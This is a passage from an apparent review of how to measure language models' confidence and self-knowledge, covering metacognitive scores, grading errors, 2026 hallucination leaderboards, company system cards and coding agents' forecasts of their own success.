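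The ratio corrects for task performance well but not perfectly. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people making two-choice judgements. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, while the ratio fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also reports that the ratio still depends somewhat on task performance, and *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* shows that it shifts with how cautiously people respond. Rahnev found that the ratio distinguished poorly between people across days, with a reliability of only 0.42 even when each estimate used 400 trials. It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models, whose behaviour varies with the prompt rather than the day.

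### Why the ratio fails on open questions

Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers. When someone asks for the capital of Australia, the chatbot names a city, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate *d*′.

Some researchers work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and high confidence as the response. The hit rate is then the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrong answers. But meta-*d*′ is calculated from the same numbers. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the ratio's numerator and denominator then come from the same table, so the ratio has to be close to 1.

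Model A, for example, left 64 of its 70 right answers unhedged (91%) and 6 of its 30 wrong ones (20%), which gives a "*d*′" of 1.37 − (−0.84) = 2.21. Meta-*d*′ calculated from the same hedges is also 2.21, so the ratio is 1. A second model's hedges separate right answers from wrong ones much less well, leaving 55 of 70 right answers and 15 of 30 wrong ones unhedged. Its "*d*′" and meta-*d*′ are both 0.79, so its ratio is also 1.

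Published ratios of this kind differ from 1 for reasons other than the quality of self-assessment they are meant to measure. In Cacioli's data, they closely followed whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Dai and Wang's ratios, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.92 on the 0–100 scale, have the same weakness. Their formulas for *d*′ and meta-*d*′ use the same two shares and differ only in the confidence level that separates high from low. This is a further reason to doubt that a 0–20 scale improves a model's self-assessment, since changing the scale changes where the replies cluster.

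Servajean and Servajean are more favourable to meta-*d*′ and recommend it whenever the task allows. They accept that a researcher can relabel open answers as right or wrong, but warn that some of the method's assumptions may then fail. Everyone cited here accepts the ratio for two-choice tasks, so the disagreement is mainly about open questions. There, Cacioli has the stronger argument, because the ratio comes out near 1 for both good and bad hedges and so can't measure how good they are.

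Liu and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem by converting multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones before calculating a similar ratio. However, picking the right answer from two is a different skill from producing it unaided, and a model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better on one task than on the other.

### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed an alternative that doesn't need an ideal observer. It starts from the entropy of correctness, which is how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see the confidence. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the entropy in bits is

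*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

It is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. The mutual information between correctness and confidence is the average amount by which seeing the confidence reduces this entropy. Dividing it by the entropy we started with gives the normalised metacognitive information:

normalised information = [*h*(overall accuracy) − Σ share(*c*) × *h*(accuracy at confidence *c*)] / *h*(overall accuracy)

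Model A is right on 70% of its 100 answers, so the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right starts at 0.88 bits of entropy. Among its 30 hedged answers, 20% are right and the entropy is 0.72 bits. Among the 70 unhedged ones, 91% are right and the entropy is 0.42 bits. The weighted average is 0.51 bits, so knowing whether an answer is hedged removes 0.37 bits, or 42% of the uncertainty.

In Dayan's example, a person judged which way a striped patch was tilted. The person got 855 of 998 judgements right, including 415 of the 420 made with high confidence and 440 of the other 578. Knowing the confidence ratings removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a judgement was right, or 16%.

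Normalised information does not show whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers, so a model that wrote 95% next to every wrong answer and 60% next to every right one would get the maximum score of 1. Its AUROC would be 0, so researchers should report both measures. Normalised information also grows with the number of confidence levels, and in small samples this growth can be due to chance. If Model C had written ten different numbers at random, each number would belong to exactly one answer and the normalised information would be 1. Researchers correct for this by shuffling the confidences among the answers many times and subtracting the average information across the shuffles. They should also use the same number of bins for every model they compare.

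Cacioli calls the measure one of metacognitive efficiency, a term psychologists also use for the meta-*d*′ ratio. But dividing by the entropy adjusts for the share of right answers and not, as the ratio does, for how much evidence the subject had. By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1 gets 0.052 bits out of a possible 0.89, or 6%, even though its ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is a perfect 1. Dayan also defines a version that divides by the ideal observer's information, but it depends on *d*′ again and so requires a task with two choices.

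A smaller dispute is whether anyone has shown that Dayan's measure suits open questions. Cacioli cites Fitousi's *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) as evidence that the measure works on tasks with many alternatives. But Fitousi writes that it is "not readily applicable" to such tasks and proposes a generalised version that doesn't use correctness. Dayan's measure can still be calculated for open questions, because it needs only right-or-wrong marks and confidences, but Fitousi's experiment had people matching faces and is weak support for using it there.

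The table gives the purpose of each score and the results for Models C and D. The information scores do not include the correction for chance.

| What you want to know | Score | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an answer marked 80% right 80% of the time? | Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| How far are the numbers from the outcomes overall? | Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Do right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
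| How accurate is the more confident half of the answers? | Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 100% |
| How much of the doubt about correctness do the numbers remove? | Normalised information | 0 | 1 |
| On a two-choice task, how much of the evidence reaches the confidence? | Meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′ | does not apply | does not apply |

### A result that came from the answer-checker

All of these scores assume that someone has marked the answers correctly. Cacioli's study shows what can happen when a program does the marking.

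Cacioli tested four small open models: Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one trained to follow instructions and a "base" version without that training. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from a trivia collection called TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, which served as a check. The models answered every question at seven temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), giving 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so the study doesn't test the confidence that models state.

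The main result in earlier versions of the paper was that less accurate models had more informative confidence on TriviaQA, with a rank correlation of −1 between accuracy and informativeness. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) repeated this result as "fully inverted rankings".

The grading program accepted only answers that matched a listed answer exactly or almost letter for letter. If the listed answer was "Canberra", it would mark "The capital of Australia is Canberra" wrong. This penalized wordy models, and the four models differed a lot in wordiness. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

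In July 2026 Cacioli changed the program to also accept any answer that contained a listed answer word for word, and recalculated everything. The table gives the TriviaQA results before and after the change, at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
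| Llama 3 instruction-trained | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral had initially been the least accurate model and had the most informative confidence, but its confidence now ranked third for informativeness. On Natural Questions its score fell even further, from 0.243 to 0.085. The average log-probability of an answer may depend on its wording as well as its truth, so Mistral's confidence may partly have predicted which answers the program would reject for being wordy.

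The rank correlation between accuracy and information is now −0.8 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions, and Cacioli has withdrawn the claim. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation from −1 to −0.8, so the TriviaQA result alone would not have refuted the claim. The Natural Questions result is stronger evidence against it. The original ranking was already fragile, because Mistral and the base Llama had differed in accuracy by about five questions in 5,000.

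Cacioli's corrected paper describes Gemma as the least informative model on both sets of questions, but the corrected figures for Natural Questions put Mistral lower, at 0.085 compared with 0.108 for Gemma. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new marking program rejected were right, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

Some findings held up. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models, though for Gemma the difference from geography was tiny (0.079 against 0.084). Gemma scored 0.275 on pop culture, so a single average would be a poor guide to how far to trust its confidence on any one subject. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was for three of the models.

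The result that looks best after the correction is for abstention, where each model keeps only the more confident half of its answers. The base Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 47.8% to 74.0%, a gain of 26 points, and Gemma's rises from 62.7% to 80.1%, a gain of 17. Ranking the four models by information gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy gain, a rank correlation of +1.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The match is also not very surprising, because the information and the gain both summarise how well the same confidences separate the same right and wrong answers. The simpler AUROC ranked the models in the same order as the information did. The gains themselves are more useful, because they show that all three models for which Cacioli gives figures could improve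 their accuracy a great deal by withholding half their answers.

Anyone who repeats this kind of study should have people grade a sample of each model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and report the grading program's mistakes separately for each model. Overall agreement between the program and the people isn't enough, because a program that wrongly rejects 10% of every model's right answers distorts a comparison less than one that wrongly rejects 2% of one model's and 18% of another's.

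### How precise a score is

Researchers usually put a confidence interval around a score by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of the questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models that answered the same questions, it's better to bootstrap the difference between their scores, because some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both.

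A bootstrap interval captures only the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Cacioli's interval for Mistral's corrected information score on TriviaQA runs from 0.189 to 0.226, or about 0.02 either way, but correcting the grading had changed that score by 0.12. More data would have narrowed the interval around the uncorrected score without bringing that score closer to the corrected value.

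A large number of answers can also make a study look more precise than it is. Cacioli's 224,000 answers come from 8,000 questions, and the comparison between models has a sample size of four. Adding more trivia questions would not show whether the pattern holds for a fifth model.

The precision of an AUROC estimate usually depends most on the number of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 wrong, and has an AUROC of 0.80. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.03. If the model gets only 10 wrong, the margin grows to about ±0.10, because the estimate depends on how confident the model was in those ten answers. Strong models make few mistakes on easy tests, so testing whether their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires harder questions or many more of them.

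## How well current models' confidence predicts their failures

Even the strongest models of late 2026 make mistakes on *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model has to answer from memory but may decline. The researchers, who work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and ranks them on public leaderboards, drew the questions from academic and industry sources.

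The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declined questions count as zero, as in the first example with Models A and B. The model's choice to answer or decline serves as a yes-or-no confidence rating, since the test doesn't record a stated confidence.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Around the end of 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This meant that the model gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 91% of all its answers were wrong.

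The table shows the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard around May, and the second from the same leaderboard after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The third comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the newest version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The last three columns are calculated from accuracy and net score, and rounding could shift the hallucination rates by up to six points.

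| When | Most accurate model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% | 74% |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% | 87% |

This is fast progress, but when Fable 5.2 fails to get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

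Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate on the newest leaderboard, at 4%. Both are recent, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest update to Argon's documentation to 13 October 2026. A low rate alone proves little, though, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the autumn leaderboard, at 1%. Judging by their names, these last two models have fewer than two billion parameters, so they can't have stored many of the facts in the test. To have such low rates, they must decline most of what they don't know.

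### What the companies report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports pre-release tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 (57 on the leaderboard's scale), slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model would show this pattern if it needed less confidence to answer but its ability to recognise its own errors had stayed about the same.

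Mythos 5.1 scored 57 in Anthropic's test, while Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, scored 43 on the public leaderboard. The reason is unclear. Fable hands some blocked questions to a weaker model, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also used only the public questions, but that probably explains little, because Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average. A 14-point gap between two tests of the same weights is a reason not to compare a company's own figure with a leaderboard's.

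OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) tests the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these cases are much higher than in normal use. Choosing conversations in which earlier models failed can also make a new model look better than it is, because the new model may fail on different ones.

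OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports one result from an internal hallucination benchmark, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then changed them back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup. Astra does much better than Sol on both sets of figures. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers interviewed by Forlini, pointed out that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

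The cards' sections on hallucination report how often the models err or decline to answer. They don't report the model's confidence in each answer, so readers can't calculate calibration error or AUROC from them.

### Knowing more, or knowing the limits

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that models had improved on factual tests mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjectured that the second kind of improvement is inherently difficult.

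Their main evidence is that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Across the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and reduced that to 5% by withholding its least confident answers. With an AUROC of 0.71, this also meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the share is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only once AUROC reaches about 0.95. A company that doesn't want to lose that many right answers will let its model keep guessing.

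They also plotted leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made by correcting and pruning an older OpenAI test. Most of the models answered nearly everything and made many errors. A few declined often, which made them more reliable when they answered but reduced the number of questions they got right. No model combined wide knowledge with few errors. Yona and colleagues also cite a training result that fits the same account, in which models trained to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules didn't learn to confess to factual errors.

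This evidence supports the claim about difficulty better than the claim about history, because a plot of models at one time can't show where their improvement came from. The AUROCs are also old, since the cited studies used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and the SimpleQA Verified data date from September 2025.

The cleanest test would be to have an older and a newer model answer every question and state a confidence each time, then compare their AUROCs on sets of questions where the two models are equally accurate, because AUROC rises when questions get easier. If the newer model knows far more but its AUROC is still around 0.8, Yona and colleagues are right. An AUROC of 0.95 or more on hard factual questions would refute their conjecture.

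The leaderboard scores fit the argument well, though they are a rougher test of it. The net score rose by 23 points from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.1 on the same version of the benchmark. If Fable 5.1 had kept GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86%, it would still have scored about 39, so extra knowledge accounts for about 19 of the 23 points.

OpenAI's own models fit it less well. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the autumn leaderboard, 24 points above GPT-5.5. It wasn't in the top three for accuracy, where third place was 65%, so it got at most 65% of the questions right. With GPT-5.5's hallucination rate, its net score would have been about 35 at best. At least 9 of the 24 points therefore came from giving a wrong answer less often when it didn't have the right one. Some of this may just be caution, since GPT-5.5 gave a right or wrong answer to 94% of the questions and Astra to at most 86%. GPT-5.5 might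 also have scored higher if it had withheld the answers it was least sure of.

Gemini 4 is the hardest case for the argument. Its accuracy can't be above about 66%, because with so few wrong answers, a higher accuracy would have put it in the top three for net score. Either it knows much less than Fable 5.2, or it declines many questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose it would get 70% right if it had to answer every question. If it still gets 60% right when it may decline, it avoids nearly all its errors while losing few correct answers. Its AUROC would then be about 0.97, assuming its confidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, and the conjecture would be wrong. If it gets only 30% right when it may decline, the same calculation gives 0.79, in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues describe. A benchmark that lets models decline can't distinguish these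 cases, but anyone with access to Gemini 4 could by making it answer the questions it declined.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Leaderboards let models choose whether to decline a question, but *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, April 2026) required them to make decisions about every answer they gave. The test has 524 items in six tasks adapted from experimental psychology, and Cacioli ran it on 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five of the tasks, the model picked an answer from a fixed set, then chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right.

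The main score is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. If each model withdrew every answer it had hedged on, Model A would withdraw 80% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, for a score of 71 points, and Model B would score about zero.

Eight models averaged at least 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4. Five models, four of them Google's, kept almost all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although it got every question right on four of the five tasks. Larger models weren't consistently better. On the task Cacioli designed to measure calibration, the score rose with size among three GPT-5.4 models (17.1, 22.4 and 27.7 points), fell with size among three Qwen models, and stayed flat among three Gemma models.

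Cacioli interprets the models that keep everything as having monitoring without control. Their behaviour is equally consistent with having no monitoring at all. Distinguishing the two would require a graded measure of confidence.

Cacioli's published ranks show little relation between how accurate models are and how well they monitor themselves. They don't support the paper's headline result that the two rankings are "largely inverted", with the most accurate models worst at spotting their errors. Cacioli leaves out R1 as an outlier and lists both ranks for 12 of the remaining 19 models. However the other seven are ranked, the rank correlation across all 19 must lie between −0.27 and +0.04. Cacioli also cites the study of four open models as agreeing, but later withdrew that study's claim of an inverted ranking.

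The individual scores are fragile too, because they depend on errors and accurate models make few. Sonnet scored 93 points on a task with 88 items, but it got only two wrong, and withdrew both. If it had kept one of the two, its average across the five tasks would have dropped from 39.4 to 29.4, and its rank from first to fourth. Cacioli also ran each model through the test only once. The division between models that withdraw selectively and models that never withdraw is more believable than the order within each group.

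### Coding agents that forecast their own success

An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, reading files and running commands. People who give an agent such a task want to know its chance of success, preferably before they pay for the run. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate this chance for 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks are realistic and require changing 107 lines of code on average, and hidden tests determine whether the result works.

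One agent did the work, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success from different information:

- Before the work, the estimator read the task description and explored the existing code, but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it judged the progress so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the finished change and explored the altered code, again without running the tests.
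- A second kind of reviewer saw the same finished work, but its instructions were to look for bugs before giving a number.

The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Succeeded | Forecast before | Review after | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
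| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate was far too high. The Brier scores were also worse than those from always guessing each model's success rate. For Claude, that guess would score 0.20, compared with 0.26 for its best method, the bug-hunting review. For Gemini, the figures are 0.17 and 0.51. Consulting several models didn't help much. The three forecasts made before the work agreed on success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

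The models date from around the end of 2025, and the gap between their stated confidence and their success rate depends heavily on how hard the tasks were for them. An agent that always states 77% confidence is badly overconfident if it succeeds 22% of the time, but would be almost perfectly calibrated if it succeeded 75% of the time. Stronger models could therefore close most of the gap just by getting better at programming. That wouldn't automatically improve AUROC, which was poor here, with most values close to chance.

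### Why a forecast can beat a review

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change distracts the reviewer by looking plausible. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. The reviewer saw tidy code that seemed to handle everything and put the chance at 82%, but the change failed.

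The difference between judgements made before and after the work isn't firmly established. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals also overlap, and no single model shows a statistically significant difference. Kaddour and colleagues note that the difference goes in the same direction in all three models, but three independent results would all go that way by chance one time in eight, and these aren't independent because they come from the same tasks. On short questions, Kale mostly found that judgements were better after answering. It is safer to conclude that reading the finished work added surprisingly little than that it did harm.

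Tracking confidence during the task added little too. It fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but by about as much in successes as in failures. Claude's dropped slightly more on the tasks where it went on to succeed. Stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful attempts as often as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the quarter mark to 0.64 at the halfway point and stayed there.

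### What looking for bugs changes

An ordinary reviewer tends to list what is right with a piece of code. In another task, a one-line change that later failed added a field to the data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after following the data further and finding that a later step would still drop the field.

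Bug-hunting estimates were the best calibrated of the three kinds for every model. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 in the ordinary review to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Bug-hunting cost about twice as much, at $0.52 a task compared with $0.23.

When estimates are far too high, anything that lowers them all will improve calibration, even if the reviewer doesn't find the right bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether bug-hunting lowered confidence more for failures than for successes. For GPT, the drops were nearly equal, at 12 points on failures and 11 on successes. A statistical correction of the ordinary review's estimates, fitted to known results, produced much better calibration, with an error of 0.01. But the ordinary review's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates must be close to 35% for nearly every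 task and would be little help in choosing which changes to check.

For the other two models, bug-hunting may have helped distinguish failures from successes. Gemini's confidence dropped by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), and with only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, confirming the effect would require a larger set of tasks.

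## Whether the confidence is about the model or about the question

A model's stated confidence can have a good AUROC without using any information about the model itself. The model only has to recognise questions that are hard for any model and state less confidence on them.

Suppose Model E answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. It states 90% confidence on every easy question and 40% on every hard one. Within each group, Model F has the same success rate as Model E, but its errors are unrelated to Model E's.

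| Questions | Model E's stated confidence | Model E right | Model E wrong | Model F right | Model F wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| 50 hard | 40% | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Model E is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC of 0.77 is in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions. But its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either the easy questions or the hard ones, and it predicts Model F's errors exactly as well as Model E's.

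### Telling the two apart

One control is to hold difficulty fixed, by comparing answers to equally hard questions or adding a difficulty rating to the statistical analysis. Model E's AUROC would then fall to 0.5. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies this control to 12 models' self-assessments, using external difficulty ratings.

The ratings need to measure how difficult questions are for language models, and human ratings do this only roughly. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the error rates of eight models with human-derived difficulty labels on two sets of competition mathematics problems and found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54.

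Researchers can also test whether another model predicts a model's errors as well as the model itself does. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done as well, and either model could have a small advantage that these figures don't show. When the researchers also showed the two models the answers, Qwen predicted both models' successes better than Llama did, probably because it had more knowledge of the material.

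Two models that fail on the same questions can predict each other's failures well even if each has private information about itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. So they looked at the questions that one model got right and another got wrong, on which Model E's AUROC would be 0.5.

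Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its own internal activations or another model's. The model's own activations gave better predictions on the factual questions where models differed, closing about 5% of the gap between the best AUROC from another model's activations and a perfect score. They gave no advantage on mathematics.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret because, on these questions, any sign that the other model will succeed is also a sign that the first will fail, so the rival classifier may do worse than chance. But such signs would themselves be specific to one model, so the result is still evidence of model-specific information, at least in the activations.

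### Asking 20 models what they can answer

Moran and Whiting looked for model-specific information in what models write. They tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before attempting a question, each model wrote a brief explanation and then stated whether it could answer correctly.

Models differ in how readily they answer yes, which can hide their agreement about which questions are hard. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 30. The ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.33. The tetrachoric correlation, which Moran and Whiting used instead, is 1 in this example. It estimates the correlation between the models' underlying levels of confidence, assuming that each model answers yes when its confidence is above its own threshold.

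They then calculated how much of the variation in hidden confidence a single factor could explain. This factor is in effect a shared ranking of the questions across all the models. They did the same for the models' right and wrong answers, then correlated the questions' positions on the two main factors. The table gives these correlations for all questions and for contested ones, meaning those that 10% to 90% of the models got right and 10% to 90% said they could answer.

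| Test set | Main confidence factor | Second factor | Correlation with performance, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
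| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The first two test sets provide fairly good evidence for one shared ranking. Moran and Whiting say law also has a single dominant factor, but its second factor is nearly as large as its first. They treat the mathematics and programming figures as exploratory because the data violated an assumption of the method.

A shared confidence ranking isn't by itself evidence against self-knowledge. Models also tend to fail on the same questions, and the main performance factor on SQuAD explains about 68% of the variation. Even models whose confidence perfectly predicted their own failures would therefore agree a good deal.

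The last two columns show that confidence matches performance mostly on questions that nearly all the models get right or nearly all get wrong. The correlation drops on contested questions partly because leaving out the extremes lowers almost any correlation.

### When one model is more confident than another

Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should do better on that question more often than chance would predict.

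Let *C* be 1 if a model says yes and 0 if it says no, and let *P* be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For models 1 and 2, the covariance between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance is

cov(*C*₁ − *C*₂, *P*₁ − *P*₂) = [cov(*C*₁, *P*₁) + cov(*C*₂, *P*₂)] − [cov(*C*₁, *P*₂) + cov(*C*₂, *P*₁)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and the second measures how well it predicts the other model's success. If confidence tracks only difficulty the two models share, the brackets roughly cancel.

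Moran and Whiting measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when the more confident model does no better than the other. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, slightly but significantly above chance.

Even these small values could arise without model-specific information about particular questions, if two models ranked the questions the same way and differed only in their threshold for saying yes. Suppose a strong model says yes to all but the hardest questions, while a weak model says yes only to the easiest. On the questions in between, only the strong model says yes, and it does better. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every test set except MATH.

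They also estimated what τ would be if each model's confidence predicted only its own successes. They shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each yes or no paired with its result, which makes the second bracket zero on average. The real τ was well below this estimate everywhere except on MATH. A model's confidence therefore predicted another model's success almost as well as its own.

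On MATH, the models' apparent self-knowledge came from the reasoning models' tendency to try the problem first. The average τ was 0.072, and it stayed about as high for pairs with similar accuracy. But when Moran and Whiting split the models by training, the median τ was 0.129 in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and not significantly above zero in pairs of the same kind.

Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because they define metacognition as assessing an ability without using it. It does count under the broader functional definition, because a model that tries a problem, detects that it is stuck and answers no has assessed its own performance. But the model still has to attempt the problem first.

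### What a single yes or no can miss

If two models each say yes to 90% of the questions, their replies can differ on at most 20% of them, and the rest are ties. Moran and Whiting also ran the models at temperature zero, which hides how close a model came to giving the other reply.

This doesn't explain away their main result, because the shuffled comparison used the same yes-or-no replies and would have lost the same detail. The test could have detected private information if it made up most of what the models' confidence contained, but could easily have missed a small amount, such as the slight advantage Ashuach and colleagues found in activations.

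Even when Moran and Whiting asked a model each question 20 times, averaging one reply from each of the 20 models predicted that model's success better than the share of yeses in its own 20 replies did, in six of seven combinations of model and test set. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.74 for the 20-model average and 0.63 for GPT-4o's own replies. The comparison isn't fair, though, because averaging over 20 models removes noise that remains in one model's replies, and the average includes reasoning models that may have tried the problem before replying.

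The questions may exaggerate how much the models share. SQuAD questions normally come with a passage. Moran and Whiting removed the passages, and some of the remaining questions may be too ambiguous for any model to answer.

It's also possible that there was little self-knowledge to find. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, one of which measured accuracy by academic subject. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a model, so a model could predict its own accuracy almost as well from how hard each subject was for models in general. Single questions leave more room for self-knowledge, since Ashuach and colleagues' models differed on 20% to 25% of them.

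Training may also change what stated confidence tracks. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before fine-tuning and much more informative afterwards.

### Passing a question to a teammate

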